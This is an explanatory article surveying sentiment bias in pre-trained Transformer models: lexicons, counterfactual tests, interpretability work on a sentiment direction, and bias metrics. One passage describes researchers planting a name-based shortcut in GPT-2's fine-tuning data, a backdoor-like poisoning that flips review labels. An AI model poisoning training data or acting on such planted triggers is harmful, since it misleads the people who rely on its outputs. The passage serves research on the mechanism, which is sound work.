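# Sentiment bias in pre-trained Transformer language models

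## What is sentiment bias in a language model?

Sentiment bias is a language model's tendency to produce more positive or more negative output because of a single word or name, when the rest of the text gives no reason for the difference. A language model is a program that learns the patterns of a language from a very large amount of text. Some words appear mostly in favourable passages of that text and others mostly in unfavourable ones, and the model learns these associations. As a result, it can misjudge whether a review is positive or negative, or generate warmer text about one country or occupation than about another.

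*Eliminating Sentiment Bias for Aspect-Level Sentiment Classification with Unsupervised Opinion Extraction* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with the sentence "There's candlelight and music". The writer mentions the music but does not rate it, so the correct sentiment label for "music" is neutral. A classifier built on a pre-trained language model is likely to predict positive. The paper reports no model output for this sentence, but its test results include a similar one, in which a diner "heard music playing" after dinner and discovered a lounge downstairs. The correct label for "music" is again neutral, and the uncorrected model predicted positive.

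### Prior and contextual polarity

The mistake is older than Transformer language models, and the terms for describing it come from work on word lists. *Recognizing Contextual Polarity in Phrase-Level Sentiment Analysis* (Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann, 2005) uses the term prior polarity for the positive, negative or neutral feeling a word carries out of context. For example, "beautiful" has a positive prior polarity and "horrid" a negative one. Contextual polarity is the feeling a writer expresses towards something in a given sentence.

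A word's polarity in context can be very different from its prior polarity. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a news report in which Philip Clapp, president of the National Environment Trust, sees "no reason at all to believe" that polluters will become reasonable. Out of context, "trust", "reason" and "reasonable" are all positive words. In the report, "Trust" is part of an organisation's name and expresses no feeling. "Reason" is negative because it follows "no", and "reasonable" is negative because it is part of the claim that Clapp rejects. "Polluters" has a negative prior polarity, but here it mostly refers to companies that pollute.

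*Recognizing Contextual Polarity* (2009), a longer account by Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann, adds other influences on a word's or phrase's sentiment. "Polluters" is an accusation in "They are polluters" but may be a plain reference when it is the subject of a sentence. "Fever" is unlikely to express any sentiment in a medical text. Israel's failure to defeat Hezbollah is good or bad news depending on the point of view.

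Wilson and colleagues built a classifier that gave every word its prior polarity regardless of context, and tested it on 3,761 occurrences of listed words in news articles. It was right 48% of the time. In 76% of its errors, a word with a non-neutral prior polarity appeared in a phrase that was neutral in context. Only 11% of the errors were reversals, where a positive word appeared in a negative expression or a negative word in a positive one. A positive answer for "music" in the candlelight sentence is an error of the more common kind, because the word is pleasant but the writer expresses no sentiment about it.

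People also find it hard to tell whether an expression is neutral. Two annotators who labelled 447 expressions for Wilson and colleagues agreed on 82% of them, and 68 of their 81 disagreements were about whether an expression was neutral. Neutral labels therefore deserve some caution, including those researchers use to catch a model's mistakes.

### Sentiment lexicons

A sentiment lexicon is a list that gives words a prior polarity. Three such lists appear often in research on sentiment bias, and they differ in what they score and in who or what assigned the scores.

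The 48% result is based on MPQA's *Subjectivity Lexicon*. (MPQA stands for Multi-Perspective Question Answering and is also the name of a collection of annotated news texts.) Wilson and colleagues started from earlier lists, added words from a dictionary and a thesaurus, and tagged each of more than 8,000 words as positive, negative, both or neutral. Negative words make up 59.7% of the list, positive words 33.1% and neutral words 6.9%. These tags don't show how strong the feeling is, but a separate tag marks whether a word is subjective in most contexts or only in some. The compilers also relied on their own judgement, for example by changing "apocalypse" to negative when an older list had it as positive.

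*VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) scores words by how positive or negative they are. Hutto and Gilbert collected over 9,000 candidate words, slang terms, abbreviations and emoticons, and had ten people rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). An entry's score is its mean rating, which is 0.9 for "okay", 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "horrible". They dropped candidates that had a mean of exactly zero or on which the raters disagreed widely, which left just over 7,500 entries. A word missing from VADER may therefore be neutral, contested or unrated.

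A single sentiment score per word can't distinguish between the word's senses. Hutto and Gilbert give the example of "catch", which is negative when it means a hidden problem in a contract but neutral when it means the fish a fisherman sells. SentiWordNet scores senses instead of words. It is built on WordNet, a database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense. *SENTIWORDNET 3.0*, by Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani, explains that every sense receives a positive, a negative and an objective score, each between 0 and 1, and that the three add up to 1. In the first version of the resource, "estimable" scored 0.75 positive and 0.25 objective in the sense of deserving respect, and 1.0 objective in the sense of something that can be estimated.

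Software produced these scores. It starts from seven clearly positive and seven clearly negative terms and follows WordNet's links to gather more senses, putting the opposites of positive senses on the negative side and vice versa. Eight classifiers then learn to sort senses by the wording of their dictionary definitions, and the software averages their outputs. Version 3.0 also passes positivity and negativity from the words in a definition to the word it defines. Scoring definitions by their wording probably pushes one sense of "music" towards positive, because Open English WordNet defines it as "any agreeable (pleasing and harmonious) sounds".

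Hutto and Gilbert, who were presenting a rival list, call SentiWordNet "very noisy". It also has a practical drawback for classifiers that work with words. It scores each sense of a word separately, so its users must first combine those scores into one. *SentiWords*, from the Italian research institute FBK, does this for roughly 155,000 words, giving each a single score between −1 and 1.

These lists record a word's sentiment according to raters, compilers or dictionary definitions. They don't measure what a language model has learned about the word, which may be different.

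### Pre-trained Transformers and fine-tuning

Transformers are neural networks that represent text as vectors, or lists of numbers, with one vector for each word or piece of a word. Each of the network's many layers updates every word's vector with information from other words in the text, so the vector for "music" differs between "the music was deafening" and "There's candlelight and music". A word's vector in a particular sentence is called its contextual representation.

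Developers first pre-train the network to predict words in a huge amount of ordinary text, with no labels for sentiment or anything else. BERT and RoBERTa learned by filling in blanks, and GPT-2 by predicting the next word. Much of the research on sentiment bias uses these three models, which date from 2018 and 2019 and are far smaller than current systems.

Fine-tuning is further training of the pre-trained model on labelled examples of one task. For sentiment, developers usually place a small classifier on top of the Transformer, which turns a vector into probabilities for positive, neutral and negative. They then adjust both the classifier and the Transformer until the answers match the labels. The labelled sets are far smaller than the pre-training text. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained on a standard set of restaurant reviews with 2,164 positive, 637 neutral and 807 negative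 examples. Fine-tuning on such a set teaches the model the task, but the model starts with whatever it already associates with "music", and fewer than one in five of the examples are neutral.

### Classifying a sentence and classifying a target

Sentence-level sentiment classification assigns one label to a whole sentence. This works for "I loved this place", but no single label fits another of Wang and colleagues' examples, "The food is tasty, but the service is terrible".

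Target sentiment classification instead identifies the sentiment towards one named thing. Researchers call the task aspect-level when that thing is part of a reviewed product or service, and they call the thing the aspect term. In the example, the aspect terms are "food" and "service", and the opinion terms, which express the feeling about them, are "tasty" and "terrible". "Tasty" makes the sentiment towards "food" positive, and "terrible" makes the sentiment towards "service" negative. A model that matches each opinion term to the right aspect term can classify both correctly without any information about how people generally feel about food.

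"There's candlelight and music" has two possible aspect terms and no opinion term for either, so the correct label for both is neutral. But a classifier has no separate way of detecting that an opinion term is missing. It must turn a vector for "music" into one of three labels, and without a word like "tasty" or "terrible" in the sentence, the associations of "music" itself can influence the result. Wang and colleagues count that more than 65% of the neutral aspect terms in the benchmark datasets have no opinion term.

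### A definition by counterfactual

A positive answer for "music" does not prove sentiment bias by itself. The model might be responding to "candlelight", or it might lean positive overall because most of its training examples were positive. A researcher can separate these explanations with a counterfactual test, which changes only one word or name in a text and checks whether the output changes.

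Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) formalize the idea in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They start with a text x containing a word that belongs to some value a of an attribute, such as a country name or an occupation. They replace that word with the corresponding word for a different value ã and leave the rest of the text unchanged, which gives the counterfactual input x̃ = cf(x, a, ã). They then measure how much the sentiment of the model's output for x̃ differs from that for x.

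The same procedure works for the candlelight sentence. Replacing "music" with "seating" leaves the correct label neutral, because the writer still rates nothing. If a model labels the "seating" version neutral and the "music" version positive, the difference comes from the replaced word, since "candlelight" appears in both versions and a general lean towards positive would affect both. Sentiment bias is therefore a shift in a model's output that comes from the sentiment the model associates with a word or name, when the context gives no reason for the shift.

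The last condition is the difficult one. If someone swaps "tasty" for "terrible", the output should change, because the opinion term is the reason for the label. Swapping "music" for "mould" would probably change it too, and few readers would object, since mould in a restaurant is bad even if the reviewer doesn't say so. The test shows that an output depends on a word, but a person still has to decide whether it should. That decision is fairly easy when two sentences differ only in someone's first name, and much harder for common nouns. Huang and colleagues deliberately leave it open. They say it is difficult to specify how a fair model would behave, suggest that law or regulators might define this, and build their method to enforce whatever specification they are given.

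### Common words, names and generated text

Sentiment bias takes three forms, which call for different tests.

The candlelight sentence illustrates sentiment bias in common words. In *Identifying and Measuring Token-Level Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Language Models with Prompts*, Garg, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) examined 400 words listed as neutral in their lexicon, which was assembled from VADER and MPQA material. They found that commonly used models had a positive or negative bias for 39.25% of these words. "Cheese", "vodka" and "December" were among those with a negative bias, though their dictionary definitions don't suggest one. The percentage depends on the lexicon, however, and the 400 words also included "deadly" and "overweight". For words like these, the models' associations may be closer to ordinary usage than the lexicon's neutral labels are.

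A classifier shows bias towards names when the sentiment it assigns to a text changes because the text mentions a different person, country or company. Such a change is harder to justify than one caused by the word "mould", because a name doesn't describe how its bearer behaved in the situation. Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad tested more than 200 sentiment analysis systems and found systematic biases by race and gender.

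Generated text has no correct label to compare with, so sentiment bias lies in how the model continues prompts. Huang and colleagues had GPT-2 write 1,000 continuations about a friend who is a baker and 1,000 about a friend who is an accountant, and the text about the baker tended to be more positive. Finding this bias requires comparing many continuations, because any single one may have nothing wrong with it.

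All three forms can overlap with social bias, the unequal treatment of groups of people. When the word names a nationality or a religion, or is a first name common in one ethnic group, a less favourable output is an example of both. But sentiment bias can also involve words that don't refer to a group. A model that marks "music" as positive doesn't disadvantage any particular group, but it scores a restaurant review as more favourable than the reviewer intended. The same definition would cover a model that rates messages as more negative when they mention Monday, or a news item as worse because of the company it names. Garg and colleagues mention market analysis and chatbots as uses where a subtle bias could lead to a different conclusion. Social bias also extends beyond sentiment. A model that treats nurses as women by default has a gender bias even if everything it writes about nurses is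 equally positive.

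## How does a Transformer learn a word's sentiment, and where does it keep it?

A Transformer learns a word's sentiment as a by-product of learning to predict text. For example, people tend to write fondly about music, so a model has to reflect that fondness to predict their words well.

### From neighbouring words to a vector

Take a model such as GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and the unfinished sentence "The music was". The network turns these words into a vector h. It also has an output vector u for every word in its vocabulary. To score a candidate word, it multiplies h and u entry by entry and adds up the results, which is written h·u. The probability of candidate w is then

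p(w) = exp(h·u_w) / Σ_v exp(h·u_v),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the next word in the training text is "lovely". A training step raises the probability of "lovely" by moving h in the direction

u_lovely − Σ_v p(v) u_v,

which is towards the word that occurred and away from the average of the words the model predicted. The step can't edit h itself, because the network computes h afresh for every sentence. It adjusts the numbers that go into the computation, and these include the input vector for "music", which the network uses in every sentence that contains the word.

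One training step changes very little, but the changes add up because, over millions of sentences, "lovely", "beautiful" and "soothing" follow "music" more often than they follow "traffic". Words of praise appear in similar places, so their output vectors share a component, and each time one of them follows "music", training adds a little of that component to what the network computes from "music". This levels off once the model predicts praise after "music" about as often as writers wrote it. BERT and RoBERTa learn in a similar way, but they predict a missing word from the words on both sides of it.

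The input vector for "music" is the same in every sentence, so it brings an average of how people write about music into a neutral sentence like "There's candlelight and music". The name of a person, country or company should acquire sentiment the same way, from the news stories, reviews and forum posts that mention it.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found sentiment at this early stage in the smallest version of GPT-2. They used a clustering algorithm to divide the vectors of a few dozen adjectives, such as "fantastic" and "dreadful", into two groups without using positive or negative labels. At the bottom of the network, this division correctly sorted every adjective they had held back for testing and 83% of verbs such as "enjoyed" and "hated". It did no better than chance on adverbs at that point, and reached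 84% only several layers later. GPT-2's pre-training task involves no sentiment labels, so the division must come from predicting text. However, the test covered only words that express feelings, not nouns like "music".

### From a vector to a shortcut

Fine-tuning can turn such an association into a rule for assigning labels. Suppose a labelled review reads "The music was lovely", and the label for "music" is positive. The model can predict this label by passing the sentiment of "lovely" to "music", or by relying on the pleasant associations "music" already has. Both methods reduce the error on this example, and training does not favour the first. The pleasant associations are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the reason for it. The shortcut fails only when a pleasant word has a neutral or negative label, and a training set with few neutral examples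 does little to correct it.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, deliberately created such a shortcut. They edited film reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. They chose the actors arbitrarily and inserted the names in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. After fine-tuning GPT-2 on this set, they tested it on about 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions: with the original actor, the "good" actor and the "bad" one. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

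| Review | Original actor | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1 | 96.8 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 69.9 | 33.4 | 87.4 |

Changing one name made the model misclassify two thirds of the negative reviews. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training set, the model misclassified every review in which name and sentiment disagreed. Accuracy on such reviews still fell by 4 points when each name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and only 80% of those reviews matched the name's usual label.

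Eshuijs and colleagues then traced the shortcut through the network by swapping internal values between runs with the planted name and runs with a random one. They found a two-stage route. In the early layers, mainly the first, the network adds features of the name to the vector at the name's position. Near the end, a few attention heads, which move information from one word's vector to another's, carry those features to the position where the model produces its label. Copying only this route's values from runs with the "bad" actor's name into runs on positive reviews with a random name lowered accuracy by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 points for the "bad" name itself. The route therefore accounts for a little over half of the effect, and it pushes the model towards a label because of the name, whatever the reviewer wrote.

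The model learned the sentiment of the names in this experiment during fine-tuning. For a word like "music", the model has already learned associations before fine-tuning, so it only has to connect them to a label. That probably takes fewer examples, but the experiment didn't test this.

### One direction for sentiment

Tigges and colleagues gave the first detailed account of how a Transformer represents and uses sentiment. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of openly available models that also learn by predicting the next word. A word's vector is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and they hypothesized that one direction d in that space corresponds to sentiment, with positive at one end and negative at the other. If so, the number h·d measures how positive a word's vector h is.

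To look for a sentiment direction, the researchers wrote short film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and collected the model's vectors at the adjectives. They then compared five methods. The simplest subtracts the mean vector of the negative adjectives from the mean vector of the positive ones. The second groups the vectors into two clusters and finds the line between them, and the third finds the line along which the vectors vary most. The fourth trains a probe, a small classifier that separates positive from negative vectors. The fifth, distributed alignment search, looks for the direction that most changes the model's output when altered. In the first layer of GPT-2, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to a random direction was at most 0.02.

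The direction also picked out sentiment in ordinary web text. For words with the most extreme values of h·d, GPT-4's labels matched the predicted polarity 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the method. The researchers checked those labels only briefly, however. Most words in the middle of the range were neutral.

A direction that matches sentiment might still play no part in the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues tested this with directional patching, which takes two texts of opposite sentiment and transfers only the sentiment component from one to the other. If o is a vector from the first text and o′ the corresponding vector from the second, the patched vector is

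o − (o·d)d + (o′·d)d,

where d has length 1. Everything else about the first text stays as it was. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, patching the direction from the fifth method reversed the predicted sentiment of every template review. They also tried it on 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with human sentiment labels, and it reversed 53.5% of the predictions. The clustering direction reversed 72.7% and 14.8%, and random directions almost none.

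Distributed alignment search optimises a direction for its effect on the output, and Tigges and colleagues warn that the method may overfit the data. The clustering algorithm did not use the output, so its figure of 14.8% is the more cautious estimate for real reviews, and it is still far above the 0.6% for a random direction.

### What removing the direction costs

The paper's best-known result comes from ablation, removing part of a model's internal state to see how much depends on it. The researchers had a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters label Treebank sentences as positive or negative without fine-tuning. They kept only sentences that contained a comma and that the model labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. When they removed the sentiment direction from every word's vector at every layer, accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50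 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

When they repeated the ablation at the commas alone, accuracy fell by 18 points. The paper's 36% figure is this drop as a share of the same 50 points above chance, but the commas account for 47% of the 38-point loss. Both percentages describe only sentences the model had already classified correctly, so they don't apply to the Treebank as a whole.

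More recent experiments with other directions found much smaller losses. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used texts labelled with emotions such as joy and anger to derive eight directions in each of two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. A probe that used only a tweet's eight scores on these directions told positive from negative tweets with 88.7% accuracy for the smaller model and 90.7% for the larger. But when they removed the directions, the models' own accuracy on tweets fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than when they removed random directions with an equally large effect on the vectors. On film reviews, the extra losses were below 0.7 points and not statistically significant.

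These results are compatible with the 76% because the interventions differed. Tigges and colleagues removed a direction optimised for its effect on sentiment predictions, and did so at every layer, while Khan and colleagues intervened at one layer with directions learned from emotion labels. Still, the small losses suggest that a model may not use everything a probe can recover from it. They also fit evidence that sentiment isn't confined to one direction. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), a probe on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.909 at separating positive from negative film reviews (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). After the researchers removed one sentiment direction and retrained the probe, it still scored 0.907.

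### Sentiment at commas and names

Tigges and colleagues found that the models move some sentiment straight from words like "incredible" to the prediction, but also collect it at places in between, including punctuation, nouns and names. The paper calls this summarisation. It would explain the 18-point loss even though a comma has no sentiment of its own.

The simplest case is the template review, which ends with "Conclusion: This movie is". In GPT-2, two attention heads in the middle layers copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb into the vector for the second occurrence of "movie", which is itself a neutral word. Later heads combine this stored sentiment with sentiment taken directly from the adjective and verb, and the model continues with a word like "great" or "terrible".

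The researchers used two-person stories to study how the larger Pythia model links sentiment to names. In one story, Carl hates parties and avoids them, Jack loves parties and joins them, and both are invited to a gala. The text ends with "Jack feels very", and the model must predict either "excited" or "nervous". Attention heads gather information about Jack's attitude at the comma after "Jack loves parties", then pass it to the repeated "Jack" and to "feels". Heads in later layers carry it from those words to the prediction.

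To find out how much the commas contribute, Tigges and colleagues swapped information between stories in which the two people had opposite tastes. Swapping the phrases and commas together reduced the model's preference for the right word by 75%. Swapping only the phrases reduced it by 38%, and only the commas by 37%. The summary stored at the punctuation also became more important, relative to the phrase, when more text followed. With no extra text after each person's preference, the full stop at its end had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase before it. With 22 tokens (words or pieces of words) of irrelevant text added, it had 1.15 times the effect. They confirmed that the repeated name matters too, but gave no separate figure for it.

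### Stored sentiment and sentiment from the sentence

The repeated "Jack" shows that a positive vector at a name isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Part of its sentiment can come from what the model learned about the name "Jack" in pre-training, which is the same in every text, and part from the current text, in which this Jack loves parties. If the story made Jack hate parties, only the second part would change.

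The sentiment a model represents at a name can come from the surrounding sentence or from what the model stores with the name. Let s(n, c) be the sentiment component at name n in context c. Comparing s(n, c) for the same name in a favourable and an unfavourable context isolates what the name picks up from its sentence. Averaging s(n, c) over many contexts, and comparing that average with the average for other names in the same contexts, isolates what the model stores with the name. In a real network, the two parts may not add up exactly to s(n, c).

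In GPT-2 and Pythia, a word's position also helps distinguish sentiment learned in pre-training from sentiment picked up from the text. These models compute a word's vector only from that word and the words before it. If a text begins with "Jack", the vector there can't reflect what the text later says about parties, so any sentiment in it comes from pre-training. The vector for the second "Jack" can contain sentiment from both sources. BERT uses the words on both sides, so even a single mention mixes the two. In "The food is tasty, but the service is terrible", BERT's vector for "service" can carry both the word's usual associations and the effect of "terrible".

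Only the effect of "terrible" is evidence of what the writer thinks. To correct sentiment bias, a method must therefore remove the stored sentiment and keep the sentiment that comes from the sentence. Erasing the whole sentiment direction from the vector would remove both.

Networks already do some of this separation themselves. Tigges and colleagues tracked 27 negated words, as in "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it", through GPT-2. The vector for "doubt" is negative in the first layer, matching the word's prior polarity, but has usually turned positive by the tenth, matching its contextual polarity. The sign changed in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on how the researchers had found the sentiment direction. The candlelight sentence contains nothing like a negation that would override the stored sentiment of "music".

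### At which layers sentiment takes effect

The negation examples suggest that a word's prior polarity dominates in early layers and its context in later ones. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) suggests that good and bad news also take effect at different depths. The paper calls the positive or negative quality of emotional content "valence" and studies it in three small chat models, Llama-3.2 (1 billion parameters) and two sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 3 billion).

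Venkatesh wrote 100 sets of good-news, bad-news and neutral prompts about study, work and personal life. In one set, the writer has just "got accepted into" a dream PhD programme, has been rejected from it, or has received an email about it. Venkatesh scored each prompt by comparing the probability that the reply begins with words like "congratulations" and "wonderful" with the probability that it begins with words like "okay", "noted" and "sorry". Venkatesh then ran the neutral prompt while replacing the internal values at one layer at a time with those from the good-news or bad-news prompt, and recorded which layer had the largest effect on the score. That layer was typically 53% to 66% of the way through the network for good news and 14% to 27% for bad news.

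In 69% of the sets for Llama, and in 80% and 85% for the two Qwen models, the score rose with the good news and fell with the bad news about the same subject, so the models weren't responding only to the topic. Venkatesh tentatively suggests that the difference in depth arises because words like "rejected" and "failed" are distinctive enough to have an effect without much context, while good news depends more on the rest of the sentence. If so, a word with a negative prior polarity would influence the output earlier than a positive one.

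This conclusion calls for caution. Several words on the negative side of the score, such as "okay" and "fine", express indifference more than bad feeling. The paper also defines a peak as the maximum change in the score, without specifying absolute change. Bad news should lower the score, so if only rises count, the "peak" for a bad-news prompt could be a layer where the replacement had almost no effect. Steering the models also gave uneven results. Adding the good-news direction to 50 neutral prompts made the score more positive for 92% to 100% of them, but the bad-news direction had a weak effect in the Qwen models and the opposite of the intended effect in Llama.

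Models also differ in which layers represent sentiment. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) finds that Gemma-4-E4B represents valence in its early layers, while Apertus-8B builds it gradually through its late layers. So a layer that works for detecting or removing sentiment in one model may not work in another.

### Valence that attaches to a label

In most of these experiments, the sentiment comes from words in the text. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) instead inserted it directly and found that it can attach to a meaningless label and influence a later choice, even when the text gives no hint of it. They were studying AI welfare, but the experiment is also a clear example of a name acquiring sentiment from its context.

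Berg and Kaiser first built a valence vector for each of seven openly available models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Another model wrote 56 short passages for each of four positive states, such as contentment and relief, and four negative ones, such as dread and frustration. They averaged each model's middle-layer vectors over the positive passages and subtracted the average over the negative ones. They then removed ten directions along which neutral passages also varied strongly.

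In the main experiment, a model describes two places with arbitrary labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each, and then chooses which one to continue in. The researchers add the valence vector, at a chosen strength and sign, while the model writes about one of the zones, and switch it off before the model chooses. Positive steering made the descriptions of that zone more pleasant and the model more likely to choose it. This is unsurprising, since the pleasant descriptions were still in the conversation.

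A second version rules out that explanation. The model first writes all the descriptions without steering. The researchers then have it process the same text again, adding the valence vector only at the passages about one zone. A Transformer stores intermediate results for earlier words in a key-value cache and uses them to produce later words. Only this cache differs between the steered and unsteered runs when the model makes its choice. The outcome measure is log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone), minus the same quantity without steering.

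In all of the seven models except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, the choice still shifted in the direction of the added valence, and it shifted more at higher strengths. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects. The effect reversed when the question was which zone to avoid, as expected if the label had become attractive or unattractive. The shift appeared even when the conversation contained only the labels and empty replies.

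The valence seemed to be tied to the zone rather than to whoever visited it. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a person named Maya, rather than the model, visited the zones. In the three models they tested, steering Maya's visits shifted the model's choice 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering the model's own visits. Steering Maya's visits also influenced predictions about what a third person, who had never been to either zone, would choose.

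The valence vectors were almost identical across four training stages of one model, OLMo-2-32B, so the representation was already there after pre-training. But the hidden valence had almost no effect on the pre-trained model's choices. The effect emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a later stage that trains a model to favour the better of two answers. A model can therefore represent sentiment that affects a particular kind of output only after further training.

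In a final experiment, the same model could use a tool that cancelled the steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under random steering.

### Particular names

None of these experiments shows whether a model stores a more positive sentiment for one real name than for another. Most were designed so that such differences would cancel out. Tigges and colleagues used 13 first names, including Anne, Carl and Jack, in every combination and gave them opposite tastes in turn, so any advantage "Anne" had over "Carl" would average out. Berg and Kaiser assigned their zone labels at random and subtracted the preference each model had without steering. Eshuijs and colleagues attached sentiment to arbitrarily chosen actors and didn't measure what GPT-2 associated with them beforehand. Venkatesh varied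 the news but not the person who received it.

These were sensible choices for studying a mechanism, because a strong association with one name could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the context. The experiments show that models represent sentiment, that this representation influences predictions, and that names can carry it. To measure how much sentiment a model attaches to "Anne" or "Carl", a researcher has to keep the sentence fixed and change the name instead.

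## How can the sentiment a model attaches to one word be measured?

The earliest measurements used static word vectors, which predate Transformers. Programs such as Word2vec and GloVe compute one vector for each word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, and that vector is the same in every sentence. A researcher studying how GloVe represents "Mexican" therefore needs to examine only one vector and doesn't have to control for the surrounding sentence.

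### A classifier for single words

Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, trained a sentiment classifier on such vectors. They started from a published list of positive and negative words, looked up each word's vector x, and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. A logistic regression learns one weight for each entry of the vector and turns the weighted sum into a probability, in this case the probability that the word is negative:

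f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x)),

where w is the list of weights. They then applied the classifier to words that ought to be neutral, such as the names of nationalities and religions. A high value of f for "Mexican" means that its vector resembles the vectors of negative words in the respects the classifier learned to use.

The value f(x) is a measurement for one word. To compare a group of t terms with vectors k_1 to k_t, Sweeney and Najafian divide each term's probability by the group's total,

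p_i = f(k_i) / Σ_j f(k_j),

and calculate how far these shares are from being equal. Their metric, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shares P and the uniform distribution U, in which every term has the share 1/t:

RNSB = D_KL(P‖U) = Σ_i p_i log(t·p_i).

The RNSB is zero when all the shares are equal. Suppose the classifier gives four nationalities probabilities of negative sentiment of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Their shares are then 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.625, and the RNSB is 0.31 with natural logarithms. Probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05 give the same score, and four probabilities of 0.9 give zero. RNSB therefore measures inequality within a group. To see how negative any one term is, a researcher has to look at the classifier's original probability for that term.

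For nationalities, the RNSB was 0.62 in GloVe, 0.19 in Word2vec and 0.01 in ConceptNet, whose vectors draw partly on curated sources. For religions it was 0.37, 0.10 and 0.03. Sweeney and Najafian assumed that the labels in their word list were unbiased, which let them attribute these differences to the vectors.

The Word Embedding Association Test, which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published in 2017, is an older method that needs no classifier. It scores a word by taking the average cosine similarity between its vector and the vectors of pleasant words, then subtracting the average for unpleasant words. Sweeney and Najafian object that the full test compares only two groups at a time, and that distances between vectors don't show how a system built on those vectors would treat people.

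Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, produced 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias and trained language systems on them to test whether higher bias scores went with more biased behaviour. They used a version of RNSB that also shows which of two groups has the more negative associations. For systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, the rank correlations were between 0.56 and 0.67. However, the classifier in that experiment separated male from female words, so the result is weak evidence about sentiment.

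The hate speech experiment is closer to sentiment. Katô and Miyao trained the classifier on pleasant and unpleasant words, applied it to names common among white and Black Americans, and compared the scores with how differently a hate speech detector treated tweets in white and African-American English. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.24, and the largest was not statistically significant. Katô and Miyao suggest that the correlations were weak because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. This is another case where a word's prior polarity differs from its contextual polarity, which no measurement of a single word can capture.

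### Taking a vector from a Transformer

A Transformer's vector for a word depends on the sentence the word is in, so a researcher must first choose which vector to measure. Li, Meka and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Skin, Digital Bias*, gave four small language models one emoji at a time, with no other text, and took the last vector in the final layer. They calculated the relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB) for each emoji of a person in a role, in the default yellow and in each of five skin tones.

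The score, averaged over the roles, was 0.006 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.031 for Mistral-7B, 0.082 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.531 for Qwen-2-1.5B. In Qwen, the yellow version had 36% of the negative sentiment and the darkest version had 30%. Equal shares would be 17% each.

Li and colleagues also ran the Word Embedding Association Test on these emojis, using sets of "good" and "bad" emojis as reference points. The two methods gave conflicting results for Mistral. RNSB assigned the largest share of negative sentiment to the darkest version and the smallest to the yellow one. The association test placed the yellow version closest to the "bad" emojis and the darkest closer to the "good" ones. A symbol's score can evidently depend as much on the reference items and the formula as on the model. An emoji on its own is also an unusual input, so its vector may differ from the one the model computes in a message.

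### The Sentiment Association Test

Garg and colleagues used the model's predictions, so they didn't have to choose a vector. They designed two tests, mainly for RoBERTa. Both use 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative reviews of films, products and restaurants.

In the Sentiment Association Test, the researchers add "It was" and a blank to the end of each review. RoBERTa gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank, and the researchers record the probability for each word they are studying. If "cheese" is more probable after negative reviews than after positive ones, they infer that the model associates "cheese" with negative sentiment.

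The difference has to exceed a threshold. Let P be a word's mean probability after the positive reviews and N its mean probability after the negative ones, with standard deviations σ_P and σ_N. The word has a positive bias if

P > N + m·σ_N

and a negative bias if

N > P + m·σ_P.

The number m sets how strict the test is. Garg and colleagues used 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and at 1.5 almost no words passed in the models without fine-tuning.

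Longer prompts, such as "the review was" followed by a blank, hid the bias because the added context dominated the prediction, so all the experiments used the short prompt. This result suggests that a word's own sentiment has less influence when the surrounding text is more informative.

### The Sentiment Shift Test

The Sentiment Shift Test measures how a word changes a model's classification of reviews. The model first classifies each review as positive or negative by whether "great" or "terrible" is the more probable completion of "It was". The researchers then add the word to the end of the review 5, 10 or 15 times and have the model classify the review again. If repeating "glare" after positive reviews makes the model classify more of them as negative, "glare" has a negative bias.

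To measure the strength of the bias, Garg and colleagues define

q = (1/n) Σ_K (Neg_Diff − Pos_Diff) / K².

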